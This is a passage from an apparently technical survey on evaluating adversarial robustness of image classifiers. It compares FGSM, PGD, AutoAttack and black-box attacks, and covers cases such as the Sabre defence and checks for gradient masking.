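The first premise is little more than a definition. The second is true, but the support can be so small that it hardly matters.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is vulnerable, meaning that its true robust accuracy is far below the figure its makers claim. Let $v$ be this starting probability, and let $m$ be the chance that all the attacks run so far would miss the weakness if it existed. A model without the weakness always passes, so after every attack has failed,

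$$P(\text{vulnerable}) = \frac{v\,m}{v\,m + (1 - v)}.$$

If the first attack would find the weakness 80% of the time, $m$ is 0.2 and its failure lowers the probability from 50% to 16.7%. A second attack of a different kind might find half of what the first missed, so its failure would halve $m$ to 0.1 and lower the probability to 9.1%. A near-copy of the first attack might find only 2% of what the first missed, so its failure would lower $m$ only to 0.196 and the probability to 16.4%.

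The table adds two variations. The first uses ten near-copies, each of which would find 2% of what all the earlier attacks missed. The second uses a starting probability of 90%. This may be more realistic for a new defence, since Carlini and colleagues report that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences.

| Attacks that have failed | Chance of a weakness, starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
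|---|---|---|
| First attack | 16.7% | 64.3% |
| First attack and one near-copy | 16.4% | 63.8% |
| First attack and ten near-copies | 14.0% | 59.5% |
| First attack and one different attack | 9.1% | 47.4% |

On these assumptions, it would take 35 near-copies to provide as much evidence as the one different attack.

The near-copy could find the weakness 80% of the time on its own, just like the first attack, and still find almost nothing that the first one missed. An evaluator who treated the two failures as independent would set $m$ to 0.04 and conclude that the chance of a weakness was 3.8%, less than a quarter of the correct figure. This kind of error is the main danger of judging an evaluation by the number of attacks in it.

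*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) has an example of such overlap. It tests classifiers of celebrity photographs with FGSM, BIM and PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.18. On an ordinary convolutional network, FGSM had a success rate of 76.3%, BIM 99.5% and PGD 100%, so FGSM and BIM could add essentially nothing to PGD's result.

The same paper trains a second network on BIM images and reports that it keeps 75.9% accuracy under FGSM and 72.4% under BIM. These results are weak evidence of robustness, because the network was trained on BIM and FGSM is a one-step version of BIM. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing with the attack used in training, even if it was the strongest one known. It is probably no longer the strongest against a model trained to resist it. In the example above, if training cut an attack's chance of exposing a weakness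 from 80% to 5%, the attack's failure would lower the probability of a weakness only from 50% to 48.7%.

### Whether an added attack can mislead

The third premise holds under per-input worst-case scoring if all the attacks stay within the same threat model and every recorded success is real. An extra attack then cannot make the reported robust accuracy a worse estimate. But readers also draw conclusions from the length of the list and the results of individual attacks, and the scoring rule does not prevent those conclusions from being wrong.

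This happened with DeepSec, which included 16 attacks. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, a complaint posted on the project's code repository, Carlini (2019) asked the maintainers to say throughout their paper that they had measured only transfer from undefended models. He noted that, before the paper was presented, a speaker at another security conference had already quoted it as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

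Individual results can mislead even when the paper also reports strong attacks. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) studies models made up of many small classifiers. Each class has a codeword of 16, 32 or 64 bits, each classifier predicts one bit, and the model chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. The classifiers share most of their layers in some versions and are fully separate in others. Philippon and Gagné ran eight l-infinity attacks (FGSM and seven variants of PGD) on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.031. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models in per cent.

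| Model | FGSM | Standard PGD | Strongest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits, layers shared by groups of four | 67.6 | 34.1 | 5.6 |
| 16 bits, separate classifiers | 67.9 | 41.1 | 26.4 |
| 64 bits, separate classifiers | 69.5 | 37.6 | 23.6 |

Under FGSM, the first two models look equally robust, but the strongest attack leaves one of them with almost five times the accuracy of the other. The third model scores above the second under FGSM but below it under the strongest attack. Philippon and Gagné avoid the problem by putting the most successful attack on each model in bold and basing their conclusions on it. A reader could still go wrong by looking for the column where a favourite model does best. Carlini and colleagues consider it useless for a paper to report that one defence does better under one attack and a rival does better under another, especially when the two attacks differ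 greatly in strength.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that adding attacks takes no time away from other work. Evaluators have limited time, and getting a fifteenth attack to run leaves them less of it to find out why the best attack failed.

### Three meanings of "complete"

The argument is appealing partly because "complete" can mean that the evaluator ran every published attack, that the set contains every kind of attack, or that a proof shows no permitted change to an input can succeed as an attack. The first premise requires the proof, but a longer list only brings an evaluator closer to having run every published attack.

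Running every published attack is hardly possible. Even AttackBench's 102 implementations cover only gradient-based attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* included 15 attacks, and each of the software platforms it examined had fewer than ten of them at the time. "Every available attack" therefore often means every attack in the library the evaluator uses. A complete list would also go out of date as soon as someone published another attack.

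Even a full set of published attacks could fail for a superficial reason. Carlini compares this to a computer that stores the least significant byte of a number in the middle, rather than at one end as current computers do. All known malware would fail on it, but only because the change stops existing programs from working, so the computer would be no more secure. Testing it against every known piece of malware would be complete in one sense but would give the wrong answer.

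DeepSec's maintainer replied that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best. This is true, but nobody can prove that DeepSec's 16 attacks are the best either. The evaluator should therefore prefer attacks that are more likely to find a weakness, which are usually those adapted to the defence.

Covering every kind of attack is a more useful goal than making the list longer. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend strong gradient-based attacks, at least one attack that uses no gradients, one that uses only the predicted label, and one that transfers examples from a similar model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* includes image corruptions as well as adversarial attacks.

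But the number of kinds depends on how the evaluator sorts the attacks. The two versions of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack are one kind when sorted by search method and two when sorted by loss, and on some models their results differ by tens of percentage points. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy all of them.

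Only a proof can show that no permitted attack succeeds. The MNIST model with a proven lower bound, mentioned earlier, shows how much difference a proof makes. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained it to make such proofs possible. Croce and Hein measured the following accuracies at an l-infinity budget of 0.3.

| Evidence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Figure reported by Zhang and colleagues | 96.38% |
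| FAB, targeted | 96.84% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 94.88% |
| Square Attack | 93.97% |
| All four attacks, per input | 93.96% |
| Proven lower bound | 93.32% |

No further attack, including any not yet invented, can lower the measured robust accuracy by more than the 0.64 points between the last two figures. Without the proof, the four results would be compatible with any true robust accuracy from 0% to 93.96%. The other three attacks together broke only one image that Square Attack had not. Given the proof, an evaluator who had used Square Attack alone would have overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.65 points, compared with 3.52 points for FAB alone.

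Proofs can rarely replace attacks. Carlini and colleagues explain that most proof methods work only on networks designed for them, and that checking even a modestly sized ordinary network often takes too much computation. When they wrote in 2019, the best defences without proofs often appeared far more robust than those with proofs. Even the MNIST proof covers only the 10,000 test digits, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on new digits.

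### Comparison, cost and simple attackers

Comparison with older work is a better reason than completeness to include a weak attack. If earlier papers reported accuracy under FGSM, a new paper that leaves it out gives readers no common figure.

*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) studies dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. It tests models trained on these images with six attacks, including FGSM as well as PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, because an existing benchmark, DD-RobustBench, prescribes that protocol. For one older distillation method, with ten synthetic images per class on a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 66.4% on clean images, 27.8% under FGSM and 23.6% under PGD. A reader can compare the FGSM figure with that of another method tested under the same protocol.

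Without a shared protocol, papers that list the same attack may have run very different tests. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) call comparisons across papers unreliable. They add that researchers enforce computing budgets inconsistently and that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. For example, DeepSec's version of FGSM succeeded less than half as often as Carlini's on the same model. Perturbation budgets also vary. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* uses 2/255 for FGSM, Philippon and Gagné use about four times as much, and the paper on celebrity photographs uses 23 times as much.

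If the older model is still available, running a strong attack on both models gives a better comparison than copying its FGSM result. If it isn't, the evaluator can report FGSM in a separate column for comparison and base the conclusion about robustness on the stronger attacks.

FGSM needs one gradient per image, compared with the 4,850 that AutoAttack used in Mao and colleagues' test, so leaving it out of an evaluation saves almost no compute. That is a good reason to include FGSM but not to rely on it, especially on small models, where stronger attacks also take little compute. In *Evasion Attacks*, a study written for teaching, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a compact MNIST network and attacked it at several l-infinity budgets. At a budget of 0.15, accuracy was 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under 20-step PGD, so 19 more gradients per image lowered the estimate by almost 28 points.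 Repeating PGD from five different random starts gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, so further runs of the same attack would have changed little.

Other weak attacks take more resources than FGSM, and the largest of these may be the evaluator's attention. Standard PGD returns the last image it reaches, even if an earlier one fooled the model. When Philippon and Gagné made it return the last successful image instead, the accuracy of their 16-bit model with separate classifiers fell by 14.7 points, from 41.1% to 26.4%. Running FGSM would not have exposed this drop, since the model's accuracy against FGSM alone was 67.9%.

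Some real attackers may have only simple tools, which is another reason to include weak attacks. Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a defence affects how to test it. A spam filter whose attackers cannot inspect the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system being tested for the worst case. But an attacker with little skill can still use strong attacks. Philippon and Gagné took FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner from the same free library, and AutoAttack is also free and needs no tuning. Carlini and colleagues add that there are few realistic situations where an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

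They are even more critical of studying attackers who don't know that a defence exists, and see no justification for it. Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against such an attacker, but only to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not making this explicit and asked others not to cite their work in support of that threat model. A defender with good evidence that attackers are limited in some way can state the limit as a threat model and report a separate figure for it, but the right test is still the strongest attack within that limit.

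Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results in a short table of diverse attacks, each carefully adapted and tuned to the defence, instead of a massive table of similar, unadapted ones. They still want authors to name every attack they ran and give its settings. But authors can omit detailed results for an attack that closely resembles another and performs about the same, and use the space to explain how they applied the attacks.

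Croce and Hein reasonably object to relying on tuning. In their survey, even papers that tried to follow these guidelines sometimes overestimated robustness, which they attribute to the lack of a reliable test that works without adjustment for each new defence. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, not a definitive one. The two positions are fairly compatible, and neither requires a long list of attacks. A fixed, diverse set guards against bad tuning, and evaluators can then work further on the attacks to look for weaknesses that the set missed.

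### Recent papers that use FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM to show that networks behave in a partly linear way and, according to Carlini and colleagues, never meant it as a strong test of robustness. An evaluation may include FGSM but should never use it as the only attack. Most papers from the last few years use other attacks as well, though they give FGSM very different amounts of weight.

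*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs FGSM and PGD at 41 budgets on MNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10, and adds the Carlini-Wagner attack, for which it reports the average distance. The FGSM curve does no harm because PGD is also measured at every budget. Philippon and Gagné chose FGSM because it is common, fast and convenient, and because it can reveal faults in the stronger attacks early. Hummel and colleagues describe it as a simple baseline that suits teaching, and they included PGD to avoid relying on a single attack. These are all sensible reasons to run FGSM, whether or not it measures robustness well.

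*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) goes further and calls FGSM a powerful attack. The formula it gives for FGSM is the general objective of every fixed-budget attack. A single step reliably achieves that objective only on a linear model. The paper also uses PGD, so readers have a stronger result.

FGSM matters most in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can carry out a written security audit of models that predict medical outcomes. The audit scores each model out of 100, and FGSM accounts for 35 of those points. The rest come from membership inference, the accuracy of the model's stated probabilities, and a simplified boundary attack. Eniolade chose FGSM as the main gradient-based test because it takes little compute and because he describes it as the most widely used attack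 in the literature. The weights come from his companion paper, which has not yet been independently peer reviewed.

One of the models, a set of decision trees for diagnosing breast cancer, received 90.41 points, above the 80 needed for the verdict "production". It had a perfect FGSM score, but its training had included FGSM examples. Decision trees also have no usable gradients, so the audit substitutes those of a logistic regression model trained on part of the same data. Eniolade acknowledges two possible explanations for the perfect score, and the evaluation does not show which is right: the model may really resist the attack, or the substitute gradients may have pointed in useless directions, making the changes little better than noise.

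A stronger attack could change the audit's verdict. The FGSM score is 1 minus the fall in AUROC. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model's AUROC is above 0.99 before the attack. If a stronger attack reduced it to 0.5, the FGSM score would fall to about 0.5 and the total score to about 73, which the audit classes as "conditional". A fall in AUROC of 0.30 would be enough to take the total score below 80.

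## Weak attacks as checks on stronger ones

Eniolade's audit uses FGSM to measure robustness, but FGSM measures it poorly. A weak attack is more useful for testing a stronger one, because the evaluator knows that the weak attack should succeed less often. If it succeeds more often, the stronger attack is faulty or has the wrong settings.

A failed attack usually proves little by itself, but a weaker attack can reveal what it missed. If FGSM breaks an input that PGD failed to break within the same perturbation budget, an adversarial example exists and PGD missed it. If FGSM breaks 520 of 1,000 images and PGD breaks 500, PGD missed at least 20. A few misses are normal, since no attack finds everything, but a stronger attack that breaks fewer inputs overall than a weaker one needs to be fixed before anyone relies on its result.

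### Five expected orderings

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists results that should make an evaluator suspicious, and the checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes similar tests. One such result is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one. The other tests compare attacks of the same kind, or compare a gradient attack with plain noise.

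An iterative attack should break more inputs than a single-step one because it recomputes the gradient at each step. If it doesn't, Athalye and colleagues suspect that the search is stuck at a local optimum. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attack's loss at every step for a single input. The loss should improve on most steps, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

An attack with a larger budget should succeed on at least as many inputs as it does with a smaller one, but DeepSec's MNIST results violated this rule. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, reports another exception, in which Auto-PGD's results on one network did not change steadily in one direction as the budget grew. On two other networks, the gradients were zero. The trained models often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1, and the paper traces the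 problem to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, as in defensive distillation. A modified DLR loss solved the problem.

Random noise should be the weakest attack, because it uses no information about the model. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If one permitted image in 100,000 fools the model, 100,000 tries have about a 63% chance of finding one. They will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion failure like the one described earlier. Noise therefore succeeds only where adversarial examples are fairly common, and if a gradient attack fails where noise succeeds, the gradient attack is working badly. If noise fails, rarer adversarial examples may still exist.

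With no limit on the size of the change, every attack should succeed on every input, because it can turn the image into one of another class. Even a finite limit can be too large for any classifier to be robust. Carlini and colleagues note that on MNIST the median l2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so no classifier can withstand changes larger than 9 on most digits. They recommend plotting accuracy against the limit until accuracy reaches zero.

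Finally, doubling the number of steps should not change the result. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although they cite work that needed a million. *MemLoss* (2025) ran this test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. More steps and random restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly, and the paper concludes that the model does not mask its gradients.

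Doubling the number of PGD steps shows whether the attack has enough of them, but not whether they go in a useful direction. On a model with zero gradients, PGD stays where it started whether it takes 40 steps or 4,000. *MemLoss* also used AutoAttack, which is better evidence because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients.

### The Sabre defence

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters each input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper in 2024. Diallo and Patras claimed that on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the best attacks succeeded against Sabre only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence.

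The paper's own results failed several of the tests above, as Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out. Robust accuracy was higher under PGD with 100 steps than under FGSM with one. The paper also listed about 92.66% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey. On Speech Commands, a collection of spoken words, the model became more accurate as the attacks became stronger:

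| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.57% |
| FGSM | 91.21% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 95.40% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 95.68% |

An attacker can always leave a recording unchanged, so accuracy under a working attack cannot be higher than the 83.57% measured without one. These faults were easy to see. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both the impossible result at 0.5 and the rising accuracies.

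The cause was a single line of code. Athalye and colleagues had introduced BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) for attacking defences with a component that has no useful gradient. The attack runs the component normally when computing the output, but replaces its gradient with that of a simpler function. Sabre's evaluation applied BPDA to the filter, using the gradient of a function that leaves its input unchanged. But the filter already had a useful gradient, and the replacement was much worse.

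After Carlini removed BPDA, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, and increasing the number of steps from seven to 100 reduced it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 was also 0%.

Diallo and Patras then changed the code three times, and Carlini broke each version with another small edit.

| Version | Why the attack failed | Change to the attack | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
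| First | BPDA hid the filter's gradient | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed away from adversarial examples | Applied BPDA to the rounding | 0% accuracy |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Left out the rounding while searching | 0% accuracy |
| Fourth | Steps along the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% accuracy |

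The second result is for a model that Carlini trained with the published code, because no trained model was available at the time. Some robustness remained only on MNIST, where the second version rounded every pixel to black or white and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. But earlier work had reported a success rate of only 13% against this rounding alone, so the rest of Sabre appears to have made the model less robust. When Carlini used finer rounding, the attack succeeded every time.

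In their reply, Diallo and Patras say that iterative attacks would beat single-step ones only if they stopped changing an input once the model misclassified it, which common implementations do not do. This is a real flaw, but it is a reason to fix the attack rather than accept its result. They also argue that the filter removes noise from the recordings and filters more strongly when there is more noise. That could explain why accuracy rose, but an attacker could still submit the original recording. They accept the theoretical objection to the result at 0.5 but answer that an attack might not find the grey image. An evaluator doesn't need an attack to find it, and by giving this answer they concede that the figure reflects the attack's failure rather than the model's robustness.

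### Indicators of attack failure

When a weaker attack outperforms a stronger one, something is wrong, but the result doesn't identify the cause. To find it, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examine the attack's search directly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* defines six indicators, each linked to a fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
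| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving near the end of the run | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Attack the whole defence |
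| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The fourth indicator does the same job as doubling the steps, without a second run. Let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss found by step $i$, for an attack that minimises its loss over $n$ steps. The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps:

$$D = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}.$$

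The check triggers if $D$ is at least 1%. If the lowest loss falls from 5 to 1 over 100 steps and is 1.2 at step 90, the last 10 steps account for 0.2 of the total drop of 4. $D$ is therefore 5%, so the attack needs more steps.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under the original attack, the more successful of two Auto-PGD attacks (one using cross-entropy loss and one using DLR loss), and the repaired version of the original attack.

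| Defence | Original attack | Best Auto-PGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, largest activations only | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Guo and colleagues, random image transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Pang and colleagues, diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues, detector | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Das and colleagues, JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 1 |
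| Sotgiu and colleagues, detector | 75 | 2 | 3 |

Every original attack triggered at least one indicator. On Xiao and colleagues' model, PGD found adversarial examples for 23% of the images but then discarded them. The PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) had the same fault at the time. PGD triggered no indicators on an undefended model, where it reduced accuracy to 0%, or on an adversarially trained model, where it reduced accuracy to 48%.

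Auto-PGD did about as well as the repaired attack on four of the defences, although on the two detectors only the cross-entropy version did. On the other three defences, using only a standard attack would have overestimated robustness by 12 to 50 points.

The indicators can also trigger when the measured accuracy may be nearly right. Pintor and colleagues ran the two Auto-PGD attacks on six more recent defences. The attacks failed on some images for every defence, even with no limit on how much they could change the image, and the researchers call all six evaluations unreliable. For one of the defences, Carmon and colleagues' model, unlimited attacks failed on three or four of ten images. Yet in Croce and Hein's much larger test of a model by the same group, FAB and Square Attack added almost nothing to Auto-PGD. An unlimited attack may get stuck far from the original image, in a region that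 an attack limited to 8/255 never reaches. The failure of an unlimited attack is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show how far off the reported accuracy is.

Other measurements of the search can be even less informative about the model. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the model first made a mistake distinguished these models better. A smooth loss curve is therefore a sign that the search is working, but it doesn't measure robustness.

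### Planted adversarial examples

Comparing a strong attack with a weak one exposes a fault only when the weak attack finds an adversarial example. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) remove this limitation by building models that are certain to have adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. The 2022 test keeps the broken model as close as possible to the defence under evaluation.

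For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample random images well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the inner images from those at the limit.
3. Check that the new classifier separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. Every image at the limit is then an adversarial example for the original.
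4. Run the evaluation's own attack on this classifier and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
5. Try about as many random images as the attack used queries, to see how hard the task is.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also scale the new layer's outputs to the range of the original logits, because some attacks fail when logits are very large or small.

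The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test with planted adversarial examples. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of them was by Sarkar and colleagues, whose original attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. Their code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted examples for every image, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

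The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, which rejects inputs that look adversarial. An attack has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector, so a detector defence needs two tests. In the first, the planted examples escape detection. In the second, the attack must find examples that the detector rejects, which shows whether the attack takes the detector into account. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

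Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In the evaluation by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked properly but was given the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test cannot detect this error because its classifier always gets the original image right. In the evaluation by Zhang and Wang, random images solved the test's task more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

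The task's difficulty depends partly on how close the new class boundary lies to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues varied this distance for Mustafa and colleagues' defence. As the task became harder, the scores of random search, PGD and Auto-PGD fell, but FAB's stayed at 1.0. On the actual defence, FAB was also the strongest of these attacks, and PGD was the weakest of the three gradient attacks, leaving 32.32% accuracy.

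One recommendation is to start with the hardest version of the task and make it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. The attack must then be compared with random search, because almost any attack will succeed if the task is easy enough. A score of 0.97 is good evidence if random search scores 0.10, but almost worthless if random search scores 0.90.

An attack that fails the test can still find real adversarial examples. Four of the improved attacks that broke published defences also scored below 0.95, so a better attack might have found more examples than they did.

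### What the checks leave open

An attack can pass some checks and still be too weak. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a new kind of randomized image classifier. Its robust accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew and, as expected, was higher under Square Attack (81.81%) than under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models (76.63%). But l-infinity adversarial images made on an ordinary network reduced it below 76.63%. The paper rightly says that stronger attacks may reduce accuracy below the AutoAttack figure.

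Automating the checks makes them easier to run but doesn't remove this limit. AutoAttack now prints warnings about randomness and zero gradients. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a tool that checks for gradient masking before running compute-intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the cases it flagged were real. That self-reported figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool missed, which are the cases that lead to overestimated robustness.

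Some of the checks also work poorly for language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even attacks with no limit on the changes could not break these models without considerable manual effort. Automated attacks often failed against undefended models too. If the unlimited attack fails on nearly every model, evaluators can learn little about any particular defence from its failure.

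The results of these checks belong outside the headline score. If PGD leaves 45% accuracy, FGSM 60% and random noise 85%, the headline figure is 45%, and the other two show that the attacks rank as expected. The evaluator should report which checks were run, their settings and results, and any repairs made after a failed check. If noise or FGSM breaks an image that PGD missed, the image still counts as broken in the per-input worst case. The evaluator should then find out why PGD missed it and run the corrected attack on all the images, since the same fault may have made PGD miss others.

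## White-box, black-box and transfer attacks

A black-box attack that breaks more inputs than a white-box one is a warning sign, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and can also use the model's parameters and gradients. A model that withstands every white-box attacker must therefore withstand every black-box attacker. By this argument, an evaluator who has run white-box attacks could leave out the others.

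### Where the argument for white-box attacks fails

Carlini and colleagues' guide covers only white-box evaluation, on the grounds that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers drawn for each input, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model.

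The argument is valid for attackers, but an evaluation runs particular attacks. Let $R(A)$ be the per-input worst-case accuracy under a set of attacks $A$. Let $W$ be everything a white-box attacker could run, $B$ everything a black-box attacker could run, and $G$ the gradient-based attacks in the evaluation. Both $B$ and $G$ are part of $W$, so

$$R(W) \le R(B) \quad\text{and}\quad R(W) \le R(G).$$

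Neither inequality determines whether $R(G)$ is above or below $R(B)$. On Xiao and colleagues' network, for example, Square Attack broke more images than any of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. This doesn't contradict the argument, because a white-box attacker could also have run Square Attack. It shows that the gradient-based attacks were far from the best a white-box attacker could do, which is a good reason to include attacks that use no gradients when evaluating white-box robustness.

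### How a model can hide its gradient

Gradient-based attacks usually fall behind in this way because of gradient masking. One cause, as with defensive distillation, is that the model's output scores are very large. Let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $y$ the correct class. The formula that Croce and Hein give for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients:

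$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_k w_k\,\nabla_x z_k, \quad\text{where } w_y = p_y - 1 \text{ and } w_k = p_k \text{ for every other class.}$$

A step along this gradient lowers the correct class's score and raises the others, with weights that depend on the probabilities. Suppose a model has three classes with logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The table shows the weights computed in 32-bit arithmetic for these logits and for the same logits multiplied by 10 and by 100.

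| Logits | Weight on the correct class | Weight on the runner-up | Weight on the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | −0.133 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the three models classify every image the same way and have the same adversarial examples. In the second row, the computer rounds the correct class's probability to 1, so that class's weight in the gradient becomes zero. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can still move, but its direction depends only on the other classes' scores. In the third row, the whole gradient is zero, so PGD cannot move.

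Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, described earlier, had this fault. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% accuracy, while Square Attack left 47.99%. The gap of almost 32 points is clear evidence that the first attack had failed. But 47.99% was also too high. Targeted Auto-PGD and FAB, which use gradients but don't rely on cross-entropy, left 41.16% and 40.73%. The black-box attack was most useful for exposing the fault, and white-box attacks with a better objective measured robustness more accurately.

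### The defences at ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues showed how common the problem was among defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. According to their slides, 13 papers there proposed defences, and nine of these claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks that stayed within each paper's stated threat model. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to about 0%, and the seventh partially.

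They distinguished three types of obfuscated gradients, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes as follows:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence has no derivative or is numerically unstable. BPDA, the technique that Sabre's evaluation misapplied, is meant for this case.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence randomizes the network or the input. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs.
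- Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from defences that run a network repeatedly and feed each output into the next run. This acts like one extremely deep network. If each of 50 runs halved the gradient, for instance, it would shrink to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size.

The textbook defines these defences as ones whose design necessarily masks gradients. But Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers can introduce components that mask gradients by accident, for example by using activation functions that saturate.

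The count shows that peer review was a poor safeguard, but it covers only one conference, so it can't be used to estimate how common gradient masking is in current defences. Checking the defences was also slow. Carlini and colleagues report that re-implementing them took five times as long as evaluating their security.

### Score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks

Researchers usually divide black-box attacks into two groups, as *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) does. Query-based attacks send many inputs to the target model and use its outputs to guide the search for adversarial examples. They are score-based if they need the model's scores, or decision-based (also called hard-label) if they need only the predicted label. Transfer attacks build adversarial examples on a substitute model and then try them on the target.

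| Attack | What it needs | What blocks it | What its success can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Class scores and many queries | Hidden or distorted scores, randomness | Masked gradients |
| Decision-based | The predicted label and usually far more queries | Tight query limits, randomness | Masked gradients and misleading scores |
| Transfer | A substitute model | A substitute with different weaknesses from the target's | Masked gradients and misleading scores |

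Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient. ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) does this with finite differences, changing one input value slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. In a common form, the estimate for input value $j$ is

$$\frac{L(x + h\,e_j) - L(x - h\,e_j)}{2h},$$

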